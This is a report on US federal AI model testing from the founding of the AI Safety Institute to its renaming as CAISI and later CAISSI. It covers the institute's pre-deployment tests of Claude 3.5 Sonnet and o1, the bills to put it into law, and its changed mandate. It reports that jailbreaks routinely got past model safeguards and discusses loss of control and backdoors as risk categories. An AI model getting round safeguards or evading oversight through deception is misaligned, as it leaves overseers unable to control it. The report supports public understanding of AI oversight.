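# Federal AI Testing After the US AI Safety Institute Became CAISI

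## Government testing of AI models and the institute that began it, 2023 to 2024

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The office focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some of these are pre-deployment tests, in which a developer hands over a model before releasing it, under a voluntary agreement.

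The office has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would remain within NIST, according to NIST (2025). President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

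- November 2023: the Commerce Department announces US AISI.
- February 2024: the institute gets its first director and a consortium of outside members.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give it access to new models.
- November and December 2024: US AISI and its British counterpart publish two joint tests, and a taskforce of federal agencies forms around the institute.
- January 2025: the institute issues its second draft of guidance on the misuse of AI models.
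- June 2025: US AISI becomes CAISI.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI.

### Why a government would test models itself

Developers test their own models and private auditors test some of them, so it isn't obvious that a government needs testers too. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, why testing shouldn't be left to companies if they already want safe products because their customers do. CSIS published the interview as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

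Kelly's answer relied mainly on the government's expertise. The defense and intelligence agencies have expertise in cyberattacks, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services have it in biological risks. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester has to know which steps of that work are hard, and much of this knowledge is secret. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), says that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that a company may not have the experts it needs or any way to reach them. Government agencies can study such risks in classified settings. Kelly also argued that laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits were producing different standards for testing, and that somebody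 had to set a common one.

A government office can also compare rival companies' unreleased models. OpenAI can't run an unreleased Anthropic model unless Anthropic gives it access, which Anthropic has little reason to do. An office that has agreements with both companies can test both models on the same tasks, and it has no product of its own to favor. A private auditor could do this too if both companies gave it access, but an auditor that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to please them. This advantage was mostly unrealized in 2024, because the rival models that US AISI used for comparison were already on public sale and anyone with an account could have tested them.

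Developers still have some advantages over government testers. They know how they built and trained a model, and they can test it for as long as they like, while a government office gets only the access the developer allows.

### Working without regulatory power

NIST does measurement research, publishes guidance and helps industry write voluntary standards, but it does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, is also voluntary. Organizations adopt it because they find it useful or because a customer expects it. Kelly presented the lack of regulatory power as a strength, since it left the institute free to revise its advice quickly and work closely with companies. She thought companies had their own reason to cooperate, because a serious accident would set the whole industry back. That is plausible,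 but the institute could do nothing if a company disliked its findings and ignored them.

An authorization creates a program or sets how much the government may spend on it, while an appropriation provides the money for a given fiscal year. If Congress authorizes $50 million a year for a testing office, the office still has nothing to spend until Congress appropriates money, and it might appropriate $10 million or nothing. An office that no statute mentions can also run on money appropriated to its parent agency, as US AISI did within NIST. When appropriations lapse, most of NIST's ordinary work stops. During one lapse, NIST posted a notice on its web pages, including *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, that it was no longer updating most of the site, while programs with other sources of money continued.

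US AISI rested on an executive order, which gives an office less protection than a statute. A president can direct an agency to use its existing powers and money, and the next president can withdraw that direction. In 2024, lawmakers introduced bills that would have codified the institute, meaning established it in statute so that the executive branch could not abolish it alone.

### Founding, leaders and first mission

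The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models." The department also wanted it to develop standards for safety, security and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for studying emerging risks and harms that AI was already causing. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also counted algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects, so weapons were only one part of its original mission.

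The executive order also had its own term, "dual-use foundation models", for the models that worried the administration most. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." Researchers usually call the last of these loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The institute's founding documents included this risk, but its published work in 2024 covered it much less than weapons and hacking.

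Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's first leaders on 7 February 2024, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's note *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had helped drive the executive order. Elham Tabassi, who became chief technology officer, came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. TIME reported that Kelly put the order's tasks first but also hoped to build the institute into a "long-term asset". The title of VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* suggests that money was a worry from the start, because the order had given NIST a great deal of new work.

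In April Raimondo added five more people, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, was the best known in the field. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Rob Reich senior advisor, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. The institute opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area partly to recruit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Kelly told CSIS that the institute was hiring researchers from MIT and Stanford to work with NIST's scientists.

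A large consortium supplemented the institute's small staff. Raimondo announced it the day after the first appointments, and it had 280 members by July 2024 and more than 290 by December, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and firms from industries such as health care and finance. Members worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and model safety and security. They first met in person that December at the University of Maryland, where they presented a template for companies to report voluntarily on how they manage risk, and work on evaluating chemical and biological misuse. The consortium gave the institute expertise it could not have hired, but not access to unreleased models.

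### The agreements of August 2024

The institute needed the developers' cooperation for that. In July Kelly told CSIS that all of the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. The formal agreements that followed on 29 August covered two companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. US AISI planned to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to suggest safety improvements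 to the companies.

These memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST announced no minimum period of access and no right to delay a release. The companies may also have had reasons beyond safety to sign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked the agreements to a growing push to regulate the catastrophic risks of AI, especially in California. A company facing that prospect might well want to be seen cooperating with a federal office that could not regulate it. Still, the agreements gave the government access it had not had before, and the institute was using them within weeks.

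### Two joint tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published the results on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December and published those results on 18 December. Both companies saw the findings before releasing their models. The institutes ran separate tests in parallel and compared notes, so the testing was only loosely "joint". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the biology results came only from US AISI.

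Both exercises covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Some evaluations were question-and-answer tests. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replied with its next action. The software ran that action as a command on an isolated virtual machine, added the output to the record, and repeated the cycle until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full run, staff tried the setup on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed prompts or settings that were limiting the model's performance.

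US AISI's main cyber test was Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. In each one, the model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text called a "flag". In the o1 test, every model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that they were less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. For software development, US AISI asked the models to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. It scored them on a scale where 0% was no improvement and 100% was the largest improvement humans had achieved.

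The results below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each "best other model" is the highest-scoring model the institutes ran for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
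| UK: "apprentice" level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: average improvement of a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small, and so were the tests. With 40 challenges, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their technical report on o1, gave its 45% score a standard error of 8 points, which on its face makes a 10-point lead look weak. The task-by-task results are more convincing, because o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

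The British figures show how much scores can depend on the test set-up. At "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% in the November results and 46% in December, again on a suite of 47 challenges. A change in the agent software could produce a shift like that, and the institutes warned that their error bars didn't account for this source of variation. The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 46% in its opening summary and 36% in its detailed results. The testers had little time, so these problems don't make the work careless, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

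In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the models' scores with those of PhD-level experts. Without tools, both models scored below the experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. When given bioinformatics software, Sonnet outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 also improved. UK AISI published nothing on biology for either model. LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills, so the public results are only indirect evidence about biological weapons.

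The safeguard results were the clearest. US AISI tested the built-in version of Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a company may have other defenses against misuse.

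The o1 test relied more on other government agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic and difficult the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The version of o1 that the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they built workarounds. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

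The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate for release. They had tested for a limited period, had spent far less on each task than a human doing it would cost, and thought that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. In the first test, they had also tuned their agents to Sonnet, so the comparison with OpenAI's models was not quite fair. On the British scale of difficulty, which runs up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, most tasks were at the lowest two levels above zero and none reached the top two. NIST did not report in either summary any change that a company made because of the findings. The scores are now out of date, since far stronger models have replaced both of these, but the tests still matter because they established that a federal office could get hold of an unreleased model, test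 it and publish what it found.

In a smaller exercise that autumn, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on three public benchmarks. NIST explained that the aim was purely to learn how to run a test across countries, and the institutes accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell models apart.

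### The taskforce and the misuse guidance

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results, US AISI formalized the help it got from other agencies by announcing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The National Security Agency took part through the Department of Defense, and the Department of Energy brought in ten national laboratories. The members were to develop new evaluation methods, assess national security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in fields from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce put Kelly's argument about government expertise into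 practice. It continued after the institute was renamed CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

The institute's advice to developers took longer. Its main document, NIST AI 800-1, covers deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models. US AISI published a first draft on 26 July 2024, with seven objectives and 21 practices, all voluntary. The draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public how they manage the risk. SIIA, a software industry trade association, objected that the science could not yet support some of the advice. It asked the institute to mark practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed, and to stop treating all such models alike.

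The second draft, released in January 2025, partly addressed these criticisms. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute received comments from more than 70 experts. The new draft added long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and adapted its advice for developers of open models. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a particular model introduces. If an attacker can already get the same help from a library or an older model, the new model adds little risk. This approach is sensible, but it requires testers to know what attackers can already do, which is often secret.

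The institute conceded in the draft that safeguards are often brittle, that test results may not carry over to the real world, and that a new model's dangerous abilities are hard to predict. The draft excluded accidental harms, so it dealt with people who misuse a model and offered much less on models that escape their operators' control, a risk the executive order had listed alongside weapons and hacking. The institute released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and asked for comments by 15 March.

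## The first attempt to put the institute into law, and the months before its renaming

In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. That put the institute at risk, because no law required the government to keep it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the institute's survival beyond 2024 was in some doubt unless Congress authorized it.

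Repealing the order would not automatically close the institute. It was part of NIST, which has its own legal authority to do measurement research, and it was running on $10 million Congress had provided in March 2024, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. But a new president could direct the Commerce Secretary to close it, reassign its staff or change its mission without a vote in Congress.

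### The Senate and House bills

Senators Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* on 18 April. Seven more senators eventually joined them, including the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three Republicans. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* in the House on 9 September. His co-sponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the House Science Committee.

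The table compares the Senate bill as the Commerce Committee rewrote it with the House bill as Obernolte introduced it.

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for creating it | 90 days after enactment | None |
| Testing | Assess AI systems, using public or volunteered information; support red-teaming | May evaluate the capabilities and limits of AI |
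| Money authorized for the office | No sum named | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Expiry | None | Six years after enactment |
| Confidential company information | Only the company and the institute may see it | No government agency may use it to regulate the company that shared it |
| NIST's power to hire experts outside the normal process | Limit rises from 15 to 30 people; lasts until the end of 2035 | Lasts two years longer |

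Both bills would have set up a consortium like the one the institute already had, and neither would have given the office power to regulate anyone or require developers to hand over models.

Obernolte's bipartisan bill, proposed while Biden was still president, left "safety" out of the center's name but kept it among the center's purposes, next to reliability, robustness, resilience and security. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) preferred the Senate's name because it matched what other countries called their institutes. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

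Their more serious complaint was that both bills described testing too indirectly. They wanted the office to be able to run tests itself, including red-teaming, because it could offer expertise that companies were unlikely to have in-house. The Senate bill had become weaker on this point. The April version had the institute working with partners to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", while the committee's version only had it "assessing" systems and "supporting" red-teaming. The criticism is less fair to the House bill, which put conducting evaluations first in its list of activities. But NIST had to create the center only if money was available, and the bill said only that the center "may" carry out those activities, so an administration that disliked frontier testing could legally have stopped it while keeping the center open.

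The Senate bill was more specific about a separate program of testbeds, or facilities for testing AI systems, which NIST and the Department of Energy would run together. The two agencies would give priority to security vulnerabilities, including autonomous hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and would use classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. The list of priorities did not include loss of control, although officials could add other capabilities. The House bill came closest to covering loss of control in its definition of red-teaming, which mentioned "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors."

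The secrecy rules also had drawbacks. Under the House bill, if a company shared evidence that its model was dangerous, no federal, state or local agency could use that evidence to regulate the company. That would encourage companies to share evidence, but it would also limit how the government could act on it. The Senate's rule, read literally, might have hindered testing. If a company could label test records confidential and restrict them to the institute's own staff, specialists from other agencies would have found it harder to help as they had with o1.

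### Support from companies and objections from Congress

On 21 October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 60 signatories. ITI and ARI (2024) urged them to authorize the institute before the end of the year and give it the resources it needed. They argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes and would "write the rules for this powerful technology" if Congress did not act.

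Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation, Carnegie Mellon University and safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also endorsed the House bill, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The signatories wanted an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation." Neither bill's section on the new office mentioned testing before release, so the signatories were asking for something more specific than either committee had written.

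Companies wanted to make their own tester permanent, which would give them a federal partner with no power to punish them and common standards to show customers. Safety groups had a different reason to sign. A weak office established by law could grow stronger later, but the next president could close one that had no law behind it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was the bill's most important opponent. When the committee considered it on 31 July, he called the institute "radical" and "run by White House political officials and members of big tech," MeriTalk reported. He complained that Biden had put NIST in charge of guiding the standards agencies would use to regulate AI. He also objected that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental harm and the amplification of social bias among the technology's risks.

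The institute's lack of regulatory power only partly answers his objection, because a regulator or state legislature can later adopt a voluntary standard and make it binding. Neither bill's section on the office ruled that out. He was less accurate about the institute's work, since neither of the pre-deployment tests it published later that year concerned social bias.

Cruz proposed replacing the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI rules in Biden's order, in the White House's AI Bill of Rights and in any similar document. No other senator supported this, but the committee did accept another of his amendments. Under the text the committee reported, the president would have had seven days to prohibit any federal policy that promoted one of 13 ideas. Some were general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Others were about AI, including the idea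 that developers should design systems to prevent disparate impacts (worse results for one group, even if nobody intends them) or check for such impacts before deployment. The institute's original mission had covered algorithmic discrimination, so the bill that would have made the institute permanent would also have stopped it from recommending much of the usual work on that subject.

In a related objection, a senior Republican Senate aide told the news site Axios (2024) that there was evidence of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The aide pointed to government staff who had previously worked for technology companies. The committee's bill would have partly addressed this concern by requiring outside fellows and contractors working on AI under the bill to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions,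 and by having inspectors general check every year who was paying them.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, had a different objection. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he told NOTUS. The House bill authorized $10 million, but even if Congress had appropriated all of it, that would only have matched the institute's existing funding. Foster thought Republicans would not support anything that might involve spending or look like regulation. His point is strong because testing frontier models requires expensive staff and computing, which a statute alone doesn't fund. Still, the institute had to exist before Congress could give it more money, and in late 2024 its survival was the more urgent problem.

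### Why neither bill passed

Both bills passed committee by voice vote, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Senate committee approved Cantwell and Young's bill on 31 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The House Science Committee approved an amended version of Obernolte's on 11 September, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*.

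After the November election, supporters had only a few weeks left. Their best chance was to attach a version to legislation that Congress had to pass anyway, especially the annual defense policy bill. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would move, and Lieu thought there was "a reasonable shot." Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had just joined the Senate bill, argued that the government couldn't afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts and that it made sense to put them together in NIST.

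House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer had been working on a deal to add a package of AI bills to must-pass legislation but did not reach one, Axios (2024) reported on 8 December. Lawmakers had published the final defense bill the day before. It did not put the institute into law, the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group (2024) reported.

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying that after the election they had abandoned more than a year of work. Axios (2024) reported more specifically that a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The two accounts are consistent. Cruz would soon chair the Commerce Committee, and his party would soon control the White House and both chambers, so he had little reason to accept a compromise in December that he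 could rewrite in January.

Young said that nobody had offered a substantive objection to the policy. Cruz's speeches seem to contradict this, though he spent more time on Biden's order and NIST's guidance than on what the bill would have the institute do. Young also said he was happy to "call it something else" if that would help. Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill on 18 December, too late to matter, and it expired when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Young and Cantwell revived their bill in February 2026, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported, and Obernolte introduced a successor to his own bill that June.

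### January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and Reuters (2025) counted the revocation among his early actions. The institute stayed open, but Kelly, its director, left on 5 February, almost exactly a year after her appointment. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that it left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

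Two days later, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) described the administration's plans for the international AI summit of 10 and 11 February, citing three unnamed people. Vice President JD Vance would lead the delegation, and Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science office would attend, but none of the institute's technical staff would go. Axios later wrote that the administration had left the institute out of the summit. This was a step back from the institute's international work, which had included joint tests with its British and Singaporean counterparts only months before.

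At the summit, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain removed "safety" from its own institute's name that same month, before the Trump administration did the same.

The institute apparently avoided the worst of the staff cuts at NIST. In February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Cuts on that scale could have badly damaged the institute, which was little more than a year old. Axios wrote that spring that it had narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

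In March WIRED reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The agreement covered work with outside partners, so the change did not in itself end any of the institute's own tests. Removing fairness had some precedent, because the Senate committee had accepted Cruz's amendment on the same subject eight months earlier. Removing "AI safety" went further, since both of the 2024 bills had kept safety as part of the office's work.

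### The draft name

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration was looking to rename the institute within days, citing two sources, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. In the draft, the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including engagement with other countries. Axios suggested that NIST's resources would show the administration's priorities better than the name would, and noted that the administration had proposed cutting budgets across the government, including NIST's.

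The administration never used the name, and in June the office became CAISI. MeriTalk later reported that officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. This explains why they wanted to move away from the 2023 name, but not why a draft from only weeks earlier had kept the word. They may have been considering several names at once, or someone senior may have objected to "safety" late in the process. Neither the Axios report nor the officials' explanation shows which.

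## What the 2025 mandate kept, dropped and added

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, in a statement that also gave CAISI six tasks. No statute described the center's work, so this list became its closest equivalent to a charter. The office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the same tasks, with little changed except "AI" to "SI".

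In the version that MeriTalk quoted, Lutnick wanted CAISI to:

- write guidelines with the rest of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security;
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
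- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off);
- develop and run evaluations with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against unnecessary foreign regulation, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

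### The June list beside the instructions of 2024

NIST said at the time that US AISI's strategic vision of May 2024 rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. These principles are too general to compare with a list of tasks. President Biden gave the institute much more detailed instructions on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which is the source of all the 2024 quotations in the table.

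| Area | 2024 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons" | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept |
| Safeguards | "test the efficacy of safety and security mitigations" | Nearest words: "improve the security of AI systems" | Left unsaid |
| Loss of control and autonomy | "system autonomy" | Missing from a list that otherwise matches | Dropped |
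| Bias and other societal harms | "discrimination and bias"; "societal risks" | Nothing | Left unsaid |
| Foreign models | No separate task | "U.S. and adversary AI systems" | Added |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | No separate task | "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" | Added |
| International work | Meetings with other countries' institutes | "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | Cooperation left unsaid; resistance to regulation added |
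| Standards | "tests, standards, and norms" | "voluntary standards"; "US dominance" | Kept, with dominance added |

Much of the June text reads like an edit of Biden's 2024 directive, which told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capacity for voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models. That testing was to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and other risks as appropriate, while the Department of Energy led on nuclear risk. Lutnick's version also calls for voluntary, unclassified testing and lists the same first three risks in the same order, but its list ends there, without system autonomy. Loss of control therefore counts as dropped, while bias, which the June list doesn't address, counts as left unsaid.

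The edit also removed most of the timetable. Biden gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, and to share the results and possible fixes with the developers and the national security adviser. He also wanted a report within 270 days, and every year after that, on what the tests had found, whether the models had needed fixes and how good the test methods were. Biden's testing depended on companies cooperating, but his instructions gave White House officials something to check. None of the six tasks on Lutnick's June list mentions testing before release, and none sets a deadline, requires a report or specifies how many evaluations CAISI must run.

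The mandate doesn't mention safeguards, but that probably matters less, because jailbreak tests like the ones US AISI ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit easily under "measure and improve the security of AI systems." The mandate did narrow the request for advice to developers. Biden had asked for guidance on how to build protections against misuse and check that they work, while Lutnick asked only for guidelines on security in general.

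Lutnick complained about "censorship" but left bias out of CAISI's tasks. This changed the mandate more than the testing. Biden had wanted the testing to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, along with guidance on people using models to harass or impersonate others. But US AISI's published tests hadn't covered social bias, so CAISI had no such program to end. The consortium's earlier research agreements, however, had encouraged members to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality, according to the Australian trade publication B&T, and NIST had removed that encouragement in March. The British government was more open about the same decision when it renamed its own institute, which it said "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech," as Fortune (2025) reported.

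The work on foreign models was the biggest addition. Biden's instructions to the institute concerned frontier models in general and the companies willing to share them. Lutnick also asked it to track how capable adversaries' models are, who is adopting them and whether they contain anything hidden. CAISI can do this work without a company's permission when the model is open-weight.

International work changed direction. In 2024, US AISI was preparing to bring other countries' institutes together in the San Francisco area, but the June 2025 list does not include cooperation with them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the whole change as a pivot "toward national security and deregulation." That description roughly fits the international work but fits the other tasks less well, since the center had never regulated anyone.

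Lutnick's remarks add to that confusion. He complained that censorship and regulations "have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards." Carvão (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory." It is unclear which of the institute's standards Lutnick meant, because all of them were voluntary.

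### "Demonstrable risks"

Lutnick told CAISI to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks" but did not define the phrase. Biden's list had ended with "other risks as appropriate," which let the institute decide what else to test.

Reading "demonstrable" to mean that the harm has already happened somewhere doesn't fit the rest of the task. The evaluations are of capabilities that "may pose risks," and two of Lutnick's three examples are biosecurity and chemical weapons, where the purpose of testing is to find out whether a model could help an attacker before anyone attempts an attack.

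It makes more sense to read "demonstrable" as meaning that a tester can show the risk in an experiment. For example, a tester can give a model a hacking challenge and see whether it finds the hidden flag. On this reading, the mandate includes hazards that have never hurt anyone, provided that somebody can build a convincing test for them. It excludes, or at least gives lower priority to, hazards that nobody yet knows how to test, which might include the combined behavior of thousands of AI agents or the abilities of a model two generations ahead of the current one.

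Even on this milder reading, an office told to focus on demonstrable risks has a weaker claim to do the exploratory research needed before a risk can be demonstrated. This is true even in the areas Lutnick named. US AISI's 2024 biology results were only indirect evidence about weapons, so a stubborn official could say they demonstrated no risk at all.

Two later federal texts are less restrictive. Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, three of President Trump's senior advisers wrote in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI." Nobody can demonstrate an unforeseen risk, so the White House evidently didn't mean to restrict the government to proven ones. The House Science Committee (2026), summarizing CAISI's tasks for a January hearing, gave the same three examples but left out "demonstrable."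 The word is still on the center's own page, though, and an official could cite it to refuse a project.

### Whether loss of control fits

The omission of "system autonomy" looks deliberate because the two lists otherwise match closely. Still, Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as," so the list is not exhaustive, and an AI system that its operators can't stop could plainly threaten national security. The Commerce Department also expected CAISI to identify "vulnerabilities and threats" in U.S. and foreign systems, and did not say that the threat had to come from a human attacker.

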